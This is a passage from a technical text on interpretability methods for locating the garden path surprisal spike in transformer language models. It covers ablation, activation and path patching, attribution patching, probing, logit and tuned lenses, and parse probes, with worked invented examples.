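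Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain how these differ. Zero ablation removes everything the component supplies, including things that are the same for every sentence. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the sentences and leave the rest in place. Zero is also an arbitrary value for most components, and it can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. (Features from sparse autoencoders, which a later section explains, are an exception, because zero is their usual value.)

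If zero-ablating a head at "deer" removes the spike, the head might distinguish objects from subjects, or it might do something more basic, such as marking "deer" as a noun. Mean ablation over many NP/Z sentences keeps the basic information, because all of those sentences have a noun in that position. Resampling the head's output from the comma version removes only what the comma changes.

The choice of ablation can change which connections count as part of a circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because a compiler had written its weights. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. It is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that asking for the best circuit for a set of sentences makes no sense without specifying the ablation. The choice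 also matters in real models. The published circuit for indirect object identification originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference under mean ablation. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median recovery was well over 100%.

An ablation study of the spike also has to cover both sentences, with and without the comma. If removing a head lowers the surprisal of "ran" by 2 bits in both, the head makes "ran" less likely in general and contributes nothing to the garden path effect.

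### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching is resample ablation that takes the replacement activation from the matched sentence. The experimenter runs the model on one sentence of the pair, overwrites one activation with the value saved from the other sentence, and lets the later layers recompute.

Early studies often had no matched sentence, so they made the second run by adding random noise to the word embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word of the same token length. In their search for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as word swaps did. Noise also seemed to break parts of the mechanism. In indirect object identification, the heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21.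 Zhang and Nanda recommended using word swaps and measuring the logit difference, and later guidance has mostly kept both. However, they tested only one direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide from the following year is largely about why direction matters.

For the spike, the two directions are:

- **Unambiguous state into the ambiguous run.** If the spike shrinks, the state that was overwritten was necessary for that part of it.
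- **Ambiguous state into the unambiguous run.** If a spike appears, that state is sufficient to produce it, even though the rest of the run has seen a comma.

(Papers usually call the runs "clean" and "corrupted", which is confusing here because neither sentence is damaged. If the spike is the behaviour to explain, the ambiguous run is the clean one.)

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. Suppose two heads carry the object reading and either is enough to cause the spike, as in an OR gate. Inserting either head's activation into the unambiguous run creates the spike, but overwriting only one in the ambiguous run doesn't remove it, because the other head still causes it. The test of necessity therefore misses both heads. If the spike needs both heads, as in an AND gate, overwriting either one removes it, but inserting only one doesn't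 create it, so the test of sufficiency misses both.

A large effect from patching a late layer also needs careful interpretation, because the patched state includes the work of every earlier component that fed into it. Copying the whole residual stream at "deer" after the last layer always recovers 100% of the effect, because it copies the prediction itself. Copying it before the first layer recovers almost nothing, because the word is "deer" in both runs. The effect of the comma reaches "deer" at the layers where recovery climbs between these extremes. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with such coarse patches and then moving on to single heads and MLP blocks.

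### What one patch recovers

Suppose the experimenter copies the output of one head at "deer" from the unambiguous run into the ambiguous run, and this raises the weight of the subject reading from 0.05 to 0.20. Then

$$P(\text{ran}) = 0.80 \times 0.0001 + 0.20 \times 0.04 = 0.00808$$

which is a surprisal of 6.95 bits. The share of the garden path effect that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{S_{\text{ambiguous}} - S_{\text{patched}}}{S_{\text{ambiguous}} - S_{\text{unambiguous}}} = \frac{8.90 - 6.95}{8.90 - 4.67} = 0.46$$

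So this one head seems to account for nearly half of the spike, but that figure depends heavily on the measure and the direction of the patch. To compare the log odds, suppose a comma after "deer" has a probability of 0.3 under the object reading and 0.0001 under the subject reading. The patch raised the odds of the subject reading from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. For the reverse patch, suppose the head has the opposite effect and divides the odds by 4.75. The weight of the subject reading in the unambiguous run then falls from 0.98 to 0.91.

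| Measure | No comma | No comma, patched | Comma | Share recovered | Share the reverse patch creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of "ran" (bits) | 8.90 | 6.95 | 4.67 | 46% | 2% |
| Log odds of "ran" against a comma (bits) | −7.09 | −4.89 | 2.68 | 22% | 23% |
| Probability of "ran" | 0.0021 | 0.0081 | 0.0392 | 16% | 7% |

The head has the same effect on the odds in both runs, but its effect on surprisal differs sharply. The probability of "ran" is roughly proportional to the weight of the subject reading, which quadruples in one direction and falls by only 7% in the other. Judged by surprisal, the head would therefore seem necessary for almost half of the spike but sufficient to produce almost none of it. The log odds give nearly the same result in both directions, so it makes sense to compare components by log odds and also report surprisal, which the experiment is meant to explain.

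The shares don't add up in surprisal either. In a hypothetical case where three heads each multiply the odds by 4.75, patching each head alone recovers 46%, for a total of 138%, but patching all three together recovers 95%.

### Following a path through the network

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component, so the result doesn't show how the effect reached the output. A head at "deer" that attends to the comma might raise the logit of "ran" directly, or it might only supply information to a later head that raises it. Path patching separates these cases by letting the patched value reach one chosen component while all the others receive the original.

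This is possible because a component's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input of a component $v$ as

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ is its saved output from the other sentence. Setting one $i_{uv}$ to 0 patches a single connection. Setting it to 1 for a chosen set of connections and 0 everywhere else tests whether that set is a complete circuit, and the result is the circuit's faithfulness:

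$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen measure, and "nothing" is the model with every connection ablated. This version of faithfulness comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. Leaving them out would be a fault in a circuit for the spike, because components that lower the surprisal of "ran" are also part of the explanation.

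Simple patching can miss much of a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and changed only the second mention of "John", they found one of the three main heads that copy the right name. They concluded that finding the whole circuit required both path patching and much manual inspection. But when they changed the earlier names instead, they found all three heads with almost every technique, so the choice of sentence pair mattered at least as much as these additional steps.

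### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes one run of the model per component at each position. This is practical for the deer pair in GPT-2 small, where patching 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks at the two positions after "hunted" that both sentences share takes 312 runs. Patching individual neurons there would take about 74,000 runs, and the model has 32,491 connections between components. Exact patching becomes impractical in larger models and longer texts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

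Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If $a$ is a component's activation in the current run and $a'$ is its value in the other run, the estimated effect on the measure $m$ is

$$\hat{I} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It assumes that the measure changes linearly between the two activations, which is often false. For example, when one position already gets almost all of a head's attention, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full change would shift the head's attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues also found that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one of them can make an important component look irrelevant.

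Attribution patching with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points on the way from one activation to the other:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|_{a + \frac{k}{K}(a' - a)}$$

The deer example shows why this helps. Suppose a component moves the log odds of the subject reading in a straight line from their ambiguous value to their unambiguous one, so that its true effect on the surprisal of "ran" is 4.23 bits. The gradient in the ambiguous run predicts 8.92 bits, and the gradient in the unambiguous run predicts 0.20 bits. Averaging the gradient over five points gives 3.35 bits, and the estimate approaches 4.23 as the number of points grows.

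The formula above moves each component's own activation. This has to be done layer by layer, so the number of gradient computations grows with the number of steps times the number of layers. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the word embeddings of the two sentences, which takes only one gradient computation per step, and they found five steps enough. Their version did best on average in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. But blending embeddings requires sentences with the same number of tokens, so it can't be applied directly to a pair that differs by a comma.

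Newer work offers a way to tell which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from the curvature of the whole network after the patched component. Their reliability score compares this curvature with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}|}, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ to the estimate removes the largest part of the error, at about three times the cost of a backward pass. Repeating the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, a model for which they put the cost of integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task.

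All of these are still estimates. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to filter components, then check the highest-scoring ones with real patches, which takes little compute once the list is short.

### Compensation and interaction between components

A component can be important even if ablating it has a small effect. In indirect object identification, when researchers ablate a head that copies the right name, other heads that were doing little start to copy it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup made up for about 70% of what the ablated component had contributed. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 2 bits to the spike would reduce the spike by only 0.6 bits.

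Ablating a component can understate its contribution to the surprisal spike if other components compensate for its loss. Ablating the suspected backups together with the main component reveals this compensation. Alternatively, holding later components at their original values prevents them from compensating, so that the experiment measures only the main component's direct effect.

A more general problem is that a head's effect may depend on what other heads are doing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that patching one place at a time generally can't detect such dependence, because it never visits the states where it would show. They propose a direct test. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the log odds of "ran" when the experimenter sets an earlier head's output to $u$ and a later head's output to $v$, with 0 meaning that the output keeps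 its original value. Then

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

is zero if the later head's effect is the same whether or not the earlier head has changed. The test takes two extra runs for each pair of values, one with both outputs replaced and one with the earlier output replaced while the later one is held in place.

For pairs of heads from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, $T$ was typically 2.6% of the later head's own effect, though the largest single value in a typical run was 17%. Adding up effects was therefore a good approximation for those heads, but it may not be for others, including those that produce the garden path effect. The test also holds the later head's output fixed, so it leaves out any effect the earlier head has by changing what the later head computes.

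### Controls for the comma, the verb and chance

The comma is a convenient way to remove the ambiguity, but it adds a token, which moves "the deer" one position further from the start of the sentence and from "hunted". A patch from one run to the other therefore transfers the effects of this shift too. The comma also changes which punctuation the model predicts next. Adding "that" to NP/S sentences causes the same problem, and disambiguating MV/RR sentences takes two extra words.

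Changing the verb keeps the length constant if both verbs are single tokens. To make their unambiguous versions, Hanna and Mueller replaced "signed" in "After the politician signed the bill" with "rejected", which requires an object, or "arrived", which can't have one. A verb swap also makes the state at the verb different in the two runs, so patching can show what that state contributes, which it can't do with the comma pair. However, the swap changes the sentence's meaning. A sentence such as "After the politician arrived the bill" is also odd without a comma, and Hanna and Mueller think this is one reason their model, Pythia-70m, had no clear preference for the correct continuation there.

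A crossed design uses both changes and so removes the problems of each. It needs four sentences (the surprisals in the second row are again invented):

| | No comma | Comma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous verb | While the man hunted the deer: 8.90 | While the man hunted, the deer: 4.67 | 4.23 |
| Intransitive verb | While the man waited the deer: 5.87 | While the man waited, the deer: 4.67 | 1.20 |

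The second row has no real ambiguity, so its 1.20 bits come from leaving out a comma. Subtracting them leaves 3.03 bits for the ambiguity. Anything that depends only on the verb, such as deer being more likely to run from hunters, is the same in both columns and cancels. The effect of the extra token also cancels if it is the same for both verbs.

The experimenter should then score components with the same subtraction. If patching a head recovers 1.95 bits with "hunted" and 1.10 bits with "waited", only 0.85 bits are due to the ambiguity, and the rest is a response to the comma. This subtracts too much if the model has not learned that "waited" takes no object, because the "waited" sentences then produce a garden path effect too. Some of the weaker networks that Futrell and colleagues tested may not have learned this.

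Components chosen at random give a baseline. Hanna and Mueller altered equal numbers of random and chosen features, and Mueller and colleagues scored random circuits alongside real ones. The random components should come from the same layers and positions as the chosen ones. In Kadu and colleagues' study, the control heads were in layers 0 to 3 and the main heads were in layers 7 and 8, so depth alone could have caused any difference between them.

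Testing on new sentences guards against findings that hold for only a few words. Kumon and Yanaka kept a test set that shared no vocabulary with the rest of their data. They also added an unrelated task, recalling which country a capital belongs to, with the important words about as far apart as in their syntactic sentences. A component that scores highly on both tasks is probably just moving information over that distance. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends repeating patching experiments with several kinds of prompts, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states.

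Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The recovered share sometimes reached tens of thousands of percent because the total effect, its denominator, was close to zero. Some garden path sentences will also have almost no effect in a given model, so it is safer to average the bits recovered and the total effect separately and then divide than to average each sentence's share.

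### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to predict a property from a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. To find the object reading, one could collect the states at nouns in parsed text, train a probe to predict whether each noun is the object of the preceding verb, and then apply it to "deer" in the ambiguous run. If $h$ is the state at "deer", the simplest version is

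$$P(\text{object} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

with a learned vector $w$ and number $b$. The result is an estimate of how strongly the model favours the object reading, layer by layer, which surprisal reveals only indirectly.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The vector at "deer" can clearly encode the object reading along a direction that no later component uses. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. If its input includes the states of both "hunted" and "deer", a flexible probe can learn that nouns right after "hunted" are usually objects, even if the model never combined the two. In the comma pair, a probe may detect only traces of the comma.

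A probe's failure isn't conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, and a probe trained on newspaper sentences may not transfer to garden paths.

To test whether the direction a probe uses affects the spike, the experimenter changes the state at "deer" along that direction and checks whether the surprisal of "ran" changes. Distributed alignment search, covered in a later section, skips the classifier and uses training to find directions that change the output when patched. Both methods must change the state at "deer" or earlier, because the state at "ran" comes too late to affect the spike.

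### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question it answers about the spike | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Does the spike need anything at all from this component? | Unnatural states; loss of basic functions |
| Mean ablation | Does the spike need what this component adds for this particular sentence? | The result depends on which sentences go into the average |
| Patching the unambiguous state into the ambiguous run | Is this component's ambiguous state necessary for the spike? | Misses components that have a backup |
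| Patching the ambiguous state into the unambiguous run | Is this component's ambiguous state sufficient for a spike? | Misses components that work only together |
| Patching two components at once | Does one component's effect depend on the other? | The number of pairs grows quickly |
| Path patching | By what route does the effect reach the prediction? | The number of paths grows quickly |
| Attribution patching | Which components are worth testing with a real patch? | Flat gradients and cancelling effects |
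| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | The same, with fewer important components missed | Slower, and still an estimate |
| Probing | Can the object reading be decoded at this layer and position? | The model may not use what the probe finds |

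## Reading the prediction layer by layer

Unlike a probe for the object reading, the unembedding is already part of every language model and needs no labelled sentences. It turns the final vector at "deer" into a score for every possible next token. Applying it to the vector after each earlier layer gives a provisional prediction at that depth, and so a surprisal for "ran". Comparing these surprisals between the sentences with and without the comma takes only two runs of the model and gives a rough idea of where in the network the spike arises.

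### The logit lens

Researchers call this method the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for GPT-2 in 2020. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at "deer" after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, then

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

and the surprisal of "ran" at layer $\ell$ is

$$S^{(\ell)}(\text{ran}) = -\log_2 \text{softmax}\big(\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)\big)_{\text{ran}}$$

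The surprisal computed from an earlier layer's vector is the surprisal the model would have if the later layers added nothing to that vector. At the last layer, it is the model's actual surprisal.

The unembedding was trained only on the last layer's output, so nothing guarantees a meaningful result at earlier layers, as Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing for Reading Times*. The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for some other models, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, its average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own average prediction. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068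 bits. In BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers, which would mean predicting another "deer" after "the deer".

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. The later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so leaving it out gives the unembedding an input unlike any it normally gets. The model may also represent the same information along different directions at different layers. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

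$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The model stays fixed while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction $p_L$ and the lens's prediction $q_\ell$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell) \big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the actual next word, so it gains nothing by learning facts about English that the model hasn't learned. The lens was much less biased than the logit lens. To check that it relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then ablated each one in the model itself. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

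But the tuned lens learns to predict the effects of later layers. Suppose some pattern in the state at layer 5 usually leads layers 6 to 12 to make verbs less likely. The tuned lens can then make "ran" less likely at layer 5, before the model has done so in a form the unembedding can decode. So the tuned lens will tend to place the spike at an earlier layer than the logit lens does, and reporting both gives a range of layers.

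The quality of the lens also matters. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) notes that a 2025 revision of the tuned lens paper describes the publicly released lenses, which most studies use, as severely undertrained.

### Finding the depth at which two sentences part

To find where the spike emerges, one can plot the surprisal of "ran" at every layer for both sentences and look at the gap between the curves:

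$$G^{(\ell)} = S^{(\ell)}(\text{ran} \mid \text{no comma}) - S^{(\ell)}(\text{ran} \mid \text{comma})$$

Before the first layer, the vector at "deer" is just the embedding of that token, so the gap is zero. (In models such as GPT-2, which add a vector for the token's position, the extra comma can cause a small difference.) At the last layer the gap equals the garden path effect. Here are some invented values for a model with four layers, ending at the surprisals used earlier:

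| After layer | No comma (bits) | Comma (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 14.00 | 14.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 12.10 | 12.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10.60 | 9.50 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 9.40 | 6.20 | 3.20 |
| 4 (output) | 8.90 | 4.67 | 4.23 |

The gap reaches half its final size in layer 3, which is one reasonable definition of the depth at which the sentences part.

The separate curves show that surprisal falls in both sentences in this example, but falls further when there is a comma. The later layers create the gap mostly by making "ran" more likely after a comma, so the components to look for are those that promote verbs there. If the curve for the ambiguous sentence rose instead, that would point to components that make "ran" less likely or its competitors more likely. Plotting the log odds of "ran" against a comma helps distinguish these two possibilities.

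Taking the difference also removes some of the lens's error. If the lens makes "ran" too unlikely by the same factor in both sentences, it distorts both curves equally and the gap between them doesn't change. An error that depends on the comma doesn't cancel, and with a bias of 4 or 5 bits, even a small uncancelled part could matter.

### Distances between hidden states in GPT-2

An older approach compares hidden states directly, without projecting them onto the vocabulary. In *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022) assembled 43 NP/Z, 20 NP/S and 20 MV/RR sentences, the largest such collection at the time. They compared the hidden states for each sentence with those for a version containing the cue that removes the ambiguity. They used the states just before the disambiguating word, which is the right position for studying the spike.

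They compared vectors using Manhattan distance and cosine similarity. The Manhattan distance between vectors $a$ and $b$ is $\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$, the sum of the absolute differences in each dimension. Cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction, and they computed it after shifting all the vectors so that their mean was zero. A few dimensions in GPT-2 have extreme values that can dominate a comparison. Manhattan distance is less sensitive to them, and it varied less from sentence to sentence than cosine similarity or surprisal did.

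As expected, the cue made more difference in ambiguous sentences than in unambiguous controls on all three measures. In the controls, adding "that" to an NP/S sentence whose verb was already unambiguous ("The coach thought the player tried to show off") hardly changed the state. Adding a comma to an NP/Z sentence also had little effect if the verb already had an object ("When the dog scratched his owner the vet took off the muzzle"). But the comma still mattered when the verb couldn't take an object ("When the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle"), so it does more than resolve the ambiguity, and such sentences are useful controls.

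The distances sometimes revealed an ambiguity that surprisal missed. In "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape", the states with and without the cue differed sharply at "cave", but the surprisal of "lit" did not. Jurayj and colleagues explain that "lit" fits either analysis, because it could be the main verb or begin a description of the cave. The state at "cave" determines the probability of every next word, while surprisal depends only on the probability of the word that actually follows. This interpretation is based on a few example sentences, though, and a distance can't show which part of the prediction has changed.

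Jurayj and colleagues used the states that feed the output and left the comparison of layers to later work. Baitalik and Datta compared layers in their 100 sentence pairs. The cosine distance between the two versions peaked on average at layer 5.43 of 12 in GPT-2 and layer 17.33 of 24 in GPT-2-medium, excluding the embedding layer. But they measured the distance at the disambiguating word, which is too late to affect the spike, so these depths describe only how the model responds to that word. Raw distances are also hard to compare across layers. In Pythia 12B, for instance, two dimensions become extreme at layer 4 and dominate the variation from then on.

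### Ordinary reading and garden paths favour different layers

Most of the evidence on surprisal at each layer comes from predicting human reading times. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models on a range of human data, mostly from ordinary text. It measured how much each layer's surprisal improved a regression that already included word length and frequency. For key-press reading times on a corpus of stories, layers 20% to 40% of the way through the network improved the fit more than three times as much as the last fifth (23.75 against 7.11, in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood). For the maze task, in which people choose between two possible next words, the last fifth improved the fit by far the most (31.81, against 1.63 for the first fifth). The tuned lens gave broadly the same pattern.

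They also found that surprisal at early layers resembles bigram surprisal, which depends only on the preceding word, while surprisal at later layers depends more on the whole context. A pure bigram prediction can't produce a garden path effect in the deer sentence. The word before "ran" is "deer" with or without a comma after "hunted", so "ran" gets the same probability in both versions.

In a follow-up study, *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) examined garden path sentences directly, using 19 models from the same three families, with 70 million to 66 billion parameters. They took 24 sentence pairs of each type, with reading times, from Huang and colleagues' experiment. As expected, early layers gave the disambiguating region almost the same surprisal in both versions. Later layers separated the two and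 came closer to the human slowdown, but every layer of every model underestimated it. Results were similar with the tuned lens, for the models that had one. They suggest that early layers react mainly to local combinations such as "the lamb remained", which is natural if one ignores what came before it.

This is the most direct evidence so far about the depth at which the spike becomes visible, but the plots don't show the spike in isolation. They show milliseconds predicted by a regression fitted separately for each layer, so a layer's result depends partly on how well its surprisal predicts ordinary reading. The plots also add the values for the disambiguating word and the word after it. The model computes the later word's surprisal at the position of the disambiguating word, so the sum includes processing that happens after the spike. Plotting the surprisal gap in bits at the disambiguating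 word alone would avoid both problems.

A second experiment tested whether deeper layers fit reading times better in the region from two words before the disambiguating word to two words after it. The table shows the number of models in which fit correlated positively with depth, and the correlation for the largest Pythia model.

| Type | Models in which fit rose with depth, ambiguous | Same, unambiguous | Pythia-12B, ambiguous | Pythia-12B, unambiguous |
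|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 18 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 0.88 | −0.83 |
| NP/S | 18 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 0.93 | −0.69 |
| NP/Z | 18 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

For MV/RR and NP/S sentences, the advantage of deep layers mostly disappears when the ambiguity is removed. For NP/Z sentences, it often remains. In Pythia-12B, it is just as strong with the disambiguating comma as without it, so something other than the ambiguity must favour deep layers there. This matters because GPT-2's surprisal predicts the most difficulty for NP/Z sentences.

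### Changes between the first and last layers

The same 2026 study asked whether a large change between the first and last layers marks words that take people more effort. If $P$ is the first layer's prediction and $Q$ is the last layer's, the surprisal update of a word $w$ is

$$\text{SU}(w) = \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two predictions over the whole vocabulary:

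$$\text{JS}(Q \,\|\, P) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Both measures improved predictions of reading times in most conditions, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence usually did best. Adding it to final-layer surprisal improved predictions further, most clearly for whole MV/RR sentences. However, the predicted garden path slowdowns were still under 10 milliseconds, and Kuribayashi and colleagues tentatively conclude that the benefit isn't specific to the slowdown caused by ambiguity.

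The surprisal update can also be larger for the easier sentence, which is a problem for a measure of garden path difficulty. In the invented example, the surprisal of "ran" falls by 7.33 bits between layers 1 and 4 with the comma, which makes the sentence easier, but by only 3.20 bits without it. This will happen whenever the surprisal of "ran" is about the same in both sentences at the first layer but lower in the easier one at the last layer, which is the pattern they found. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't have this built-in problem, because it depends on every word in the vocabulary.

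### Resolution depth

A comparison of the first and last layers ignores everything in between. Riccio and Maturo propose a measure of where in the network a word's surprisal changes. If $s_i$ is the surprisal after layer $i$ of $L$, the resolution depth of a word $w$ is

$$D(w) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\, |s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac{1}{2}}{L}$$

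This is an average of the layers' depths, weighted by how much the surprisal changes at each. It is near 0 if all the change happens in the first layers, near 1 if it happens in the last, and 0.5 if it is spread evenly.

They tested it on ordinary text rather than garden path sentences, using ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and 81,957 words from eight collections of English reading times. People read words with a high resolution depth, and the words after them, more slowly than other words with the same final surprisal. The effect was small. Resolution depth improved predictions of reading times for new text by 0.00026 nats per word (p = 0.001), about 2% of the improvement from surprisal itself. The effect also varied between collections. In an analysis that treated the eight collections as a sample of possible texts, the average gain was 0.00007 nats per word and was not statistically significant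 (p = 0.37).

The gain disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers, and four untrained networks showed no gain when read with the logit lens. In trained models, much of the logit-lens gain came from the first step after the embedding. GPT-2 and OPT use the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so the first readout gives the next word a surprisal of tens of nats. With controls from the same lens and without the embedding readout, the logit-lens gain fell to 0.01 (p = 0.39). The gain therefore depends on the learned corrections of the tuned lens.

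For a garden path sentence, it is better to compute resolution depth from the gap in surprisal at "ran" between the versions with and without the comma. In the invented example, the resolution depth of "ran" itself is 0.39 without the comma and 0.49 with it, but both figures include the early drop in surprisal that the two sentences share. Applying the same formula to the gap removes the shared drop and gives 0.61, which is in the third of the four layers.

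### From a depth to a component

A readout shows when a difference becomes visible in the token predictions, which may be many layers after the responsible component acts. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies information about the comma to "deer" in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode, and an MLP block in layer 9 uses that information to promote verbs. The logit lens would show the gap opening at layer 9, although ablating the head in layer 3 would also close it. Components at the comma may have prepared the information even earlier, and a readout at "deer" doesn't cover them.

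The model may already have registered the comma in early layers that show no gap, because a layer's state holds far more than its provisional prediction. Tsipidi and colleagues found that in English, the full states of early layers were better than surprisal at predicting how long people first look at a word.

A gap that opens at some layer does not prove that the model's predictions depend on that layer. When Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only deleting the first made its predictions on ordinary text much worse. Predictions on garden path sentences could be more sensitive to these deletions, but only an intervention can show whether they are.

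A study that used a readout to locate the spike would therefore need several checks. It would report how far the lens diverges from the model's output at "deer" in each layer, to show where the lens is too inaccurate to trust. It would test sentences with an intransitive verb, such as "waited", to measure how much of the gap is a response to the comma alone. It would also include an untrained network as a baseline, because the comma slightly changes the state at "deer" even when the weights are random.

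Newer models also need testing, because the garden path results at each layer come from GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, all released by 2023. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) applied the logit lens to 12 newer models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, but used encyclopedic texts and people reading English as a second language. The average layer depth, weighted by how well each layer predicted reading times, was between 0.49 and 0.68 of the way through the network, and there was no sign that one layer was best for all the models.

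Knowing even roughly where the gap grows saves work in the next stage. In the four-layer example, it grows most in layer 3, so patching could begin with that layer's heads and MLP block at "deer" and then move back to the earlier components that feed into them.

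## Parse probes and whether the model uses what they find

Layer-by-layer readouts show how surprising "ran" would be at each depth, but not how the model analyses "the deer" there. A probe trained on parsed text can estimate that analysis from the states at "hunted" and "deer", but testing whether the model's prediction depends on what the probe finds requires changing the activations. Two studies from before 2025 ran this test on garden path sentences, one in GPT-2 and the other in Pythia. Newer work has made their largest effects harder to interpret.

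### Grammar as distance

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, started from an existing probe by Hewitt and Manning. A dependency parse links every word except the main verb to the word it depends on, such as "the" to "deer" or an object to its verb. The number of links between two words is their distance in the parse. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that reproduces these distances from the model's states:

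$$\| B(h_i - h_j) \|^2 \approx \text{distance between words } i \text{ and } j$$

Linking all the words so that the total estimated distance between linked words is as small as possible gives a parse. On GPT-2 XL, the estimated distances had a correlation of 0.85 with the true distances, as high as for the bidirectional model BERT-base.

In "Even though the band left the party went on", this method made "party" the object of "left" until the model read "went". The model's state at "party" was closer to its state at "went" than to its state at "left", so the shortest set of links ran through "went", and the link between "left" and "party" disappeared. This gave the right parse, but too late to affect the surprisal of "went".

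The distance probe has two drawbacks for studying the spike. It has to connect every word, so it can't leave "party" unattached until its verb appears. It also gives only one parse, but interpreting the spike requires a probability for each possible parse.

### From activations to parser actions

Eisape and colleagues therefore built probes that predict the actions of a shift-reduce parser, which reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a stack of words that may still need links. At each step, the parser takes one of three actions. GEN adds the next word to the stack. LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC each link the top two words, making one depend on the other, and remove the dependent word from the stack. The dependent is the lower word in LEFT-ARC and the top word in RIGHT-ARC.

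In the deer sentence, once the parser has linked "While" and "man" to "hunted", it continues like this:

| Stack (top word last) | Next action |
|---|---|
| hunted | GEN adds "the" |
| hunted, the | GEN adds "deer" |
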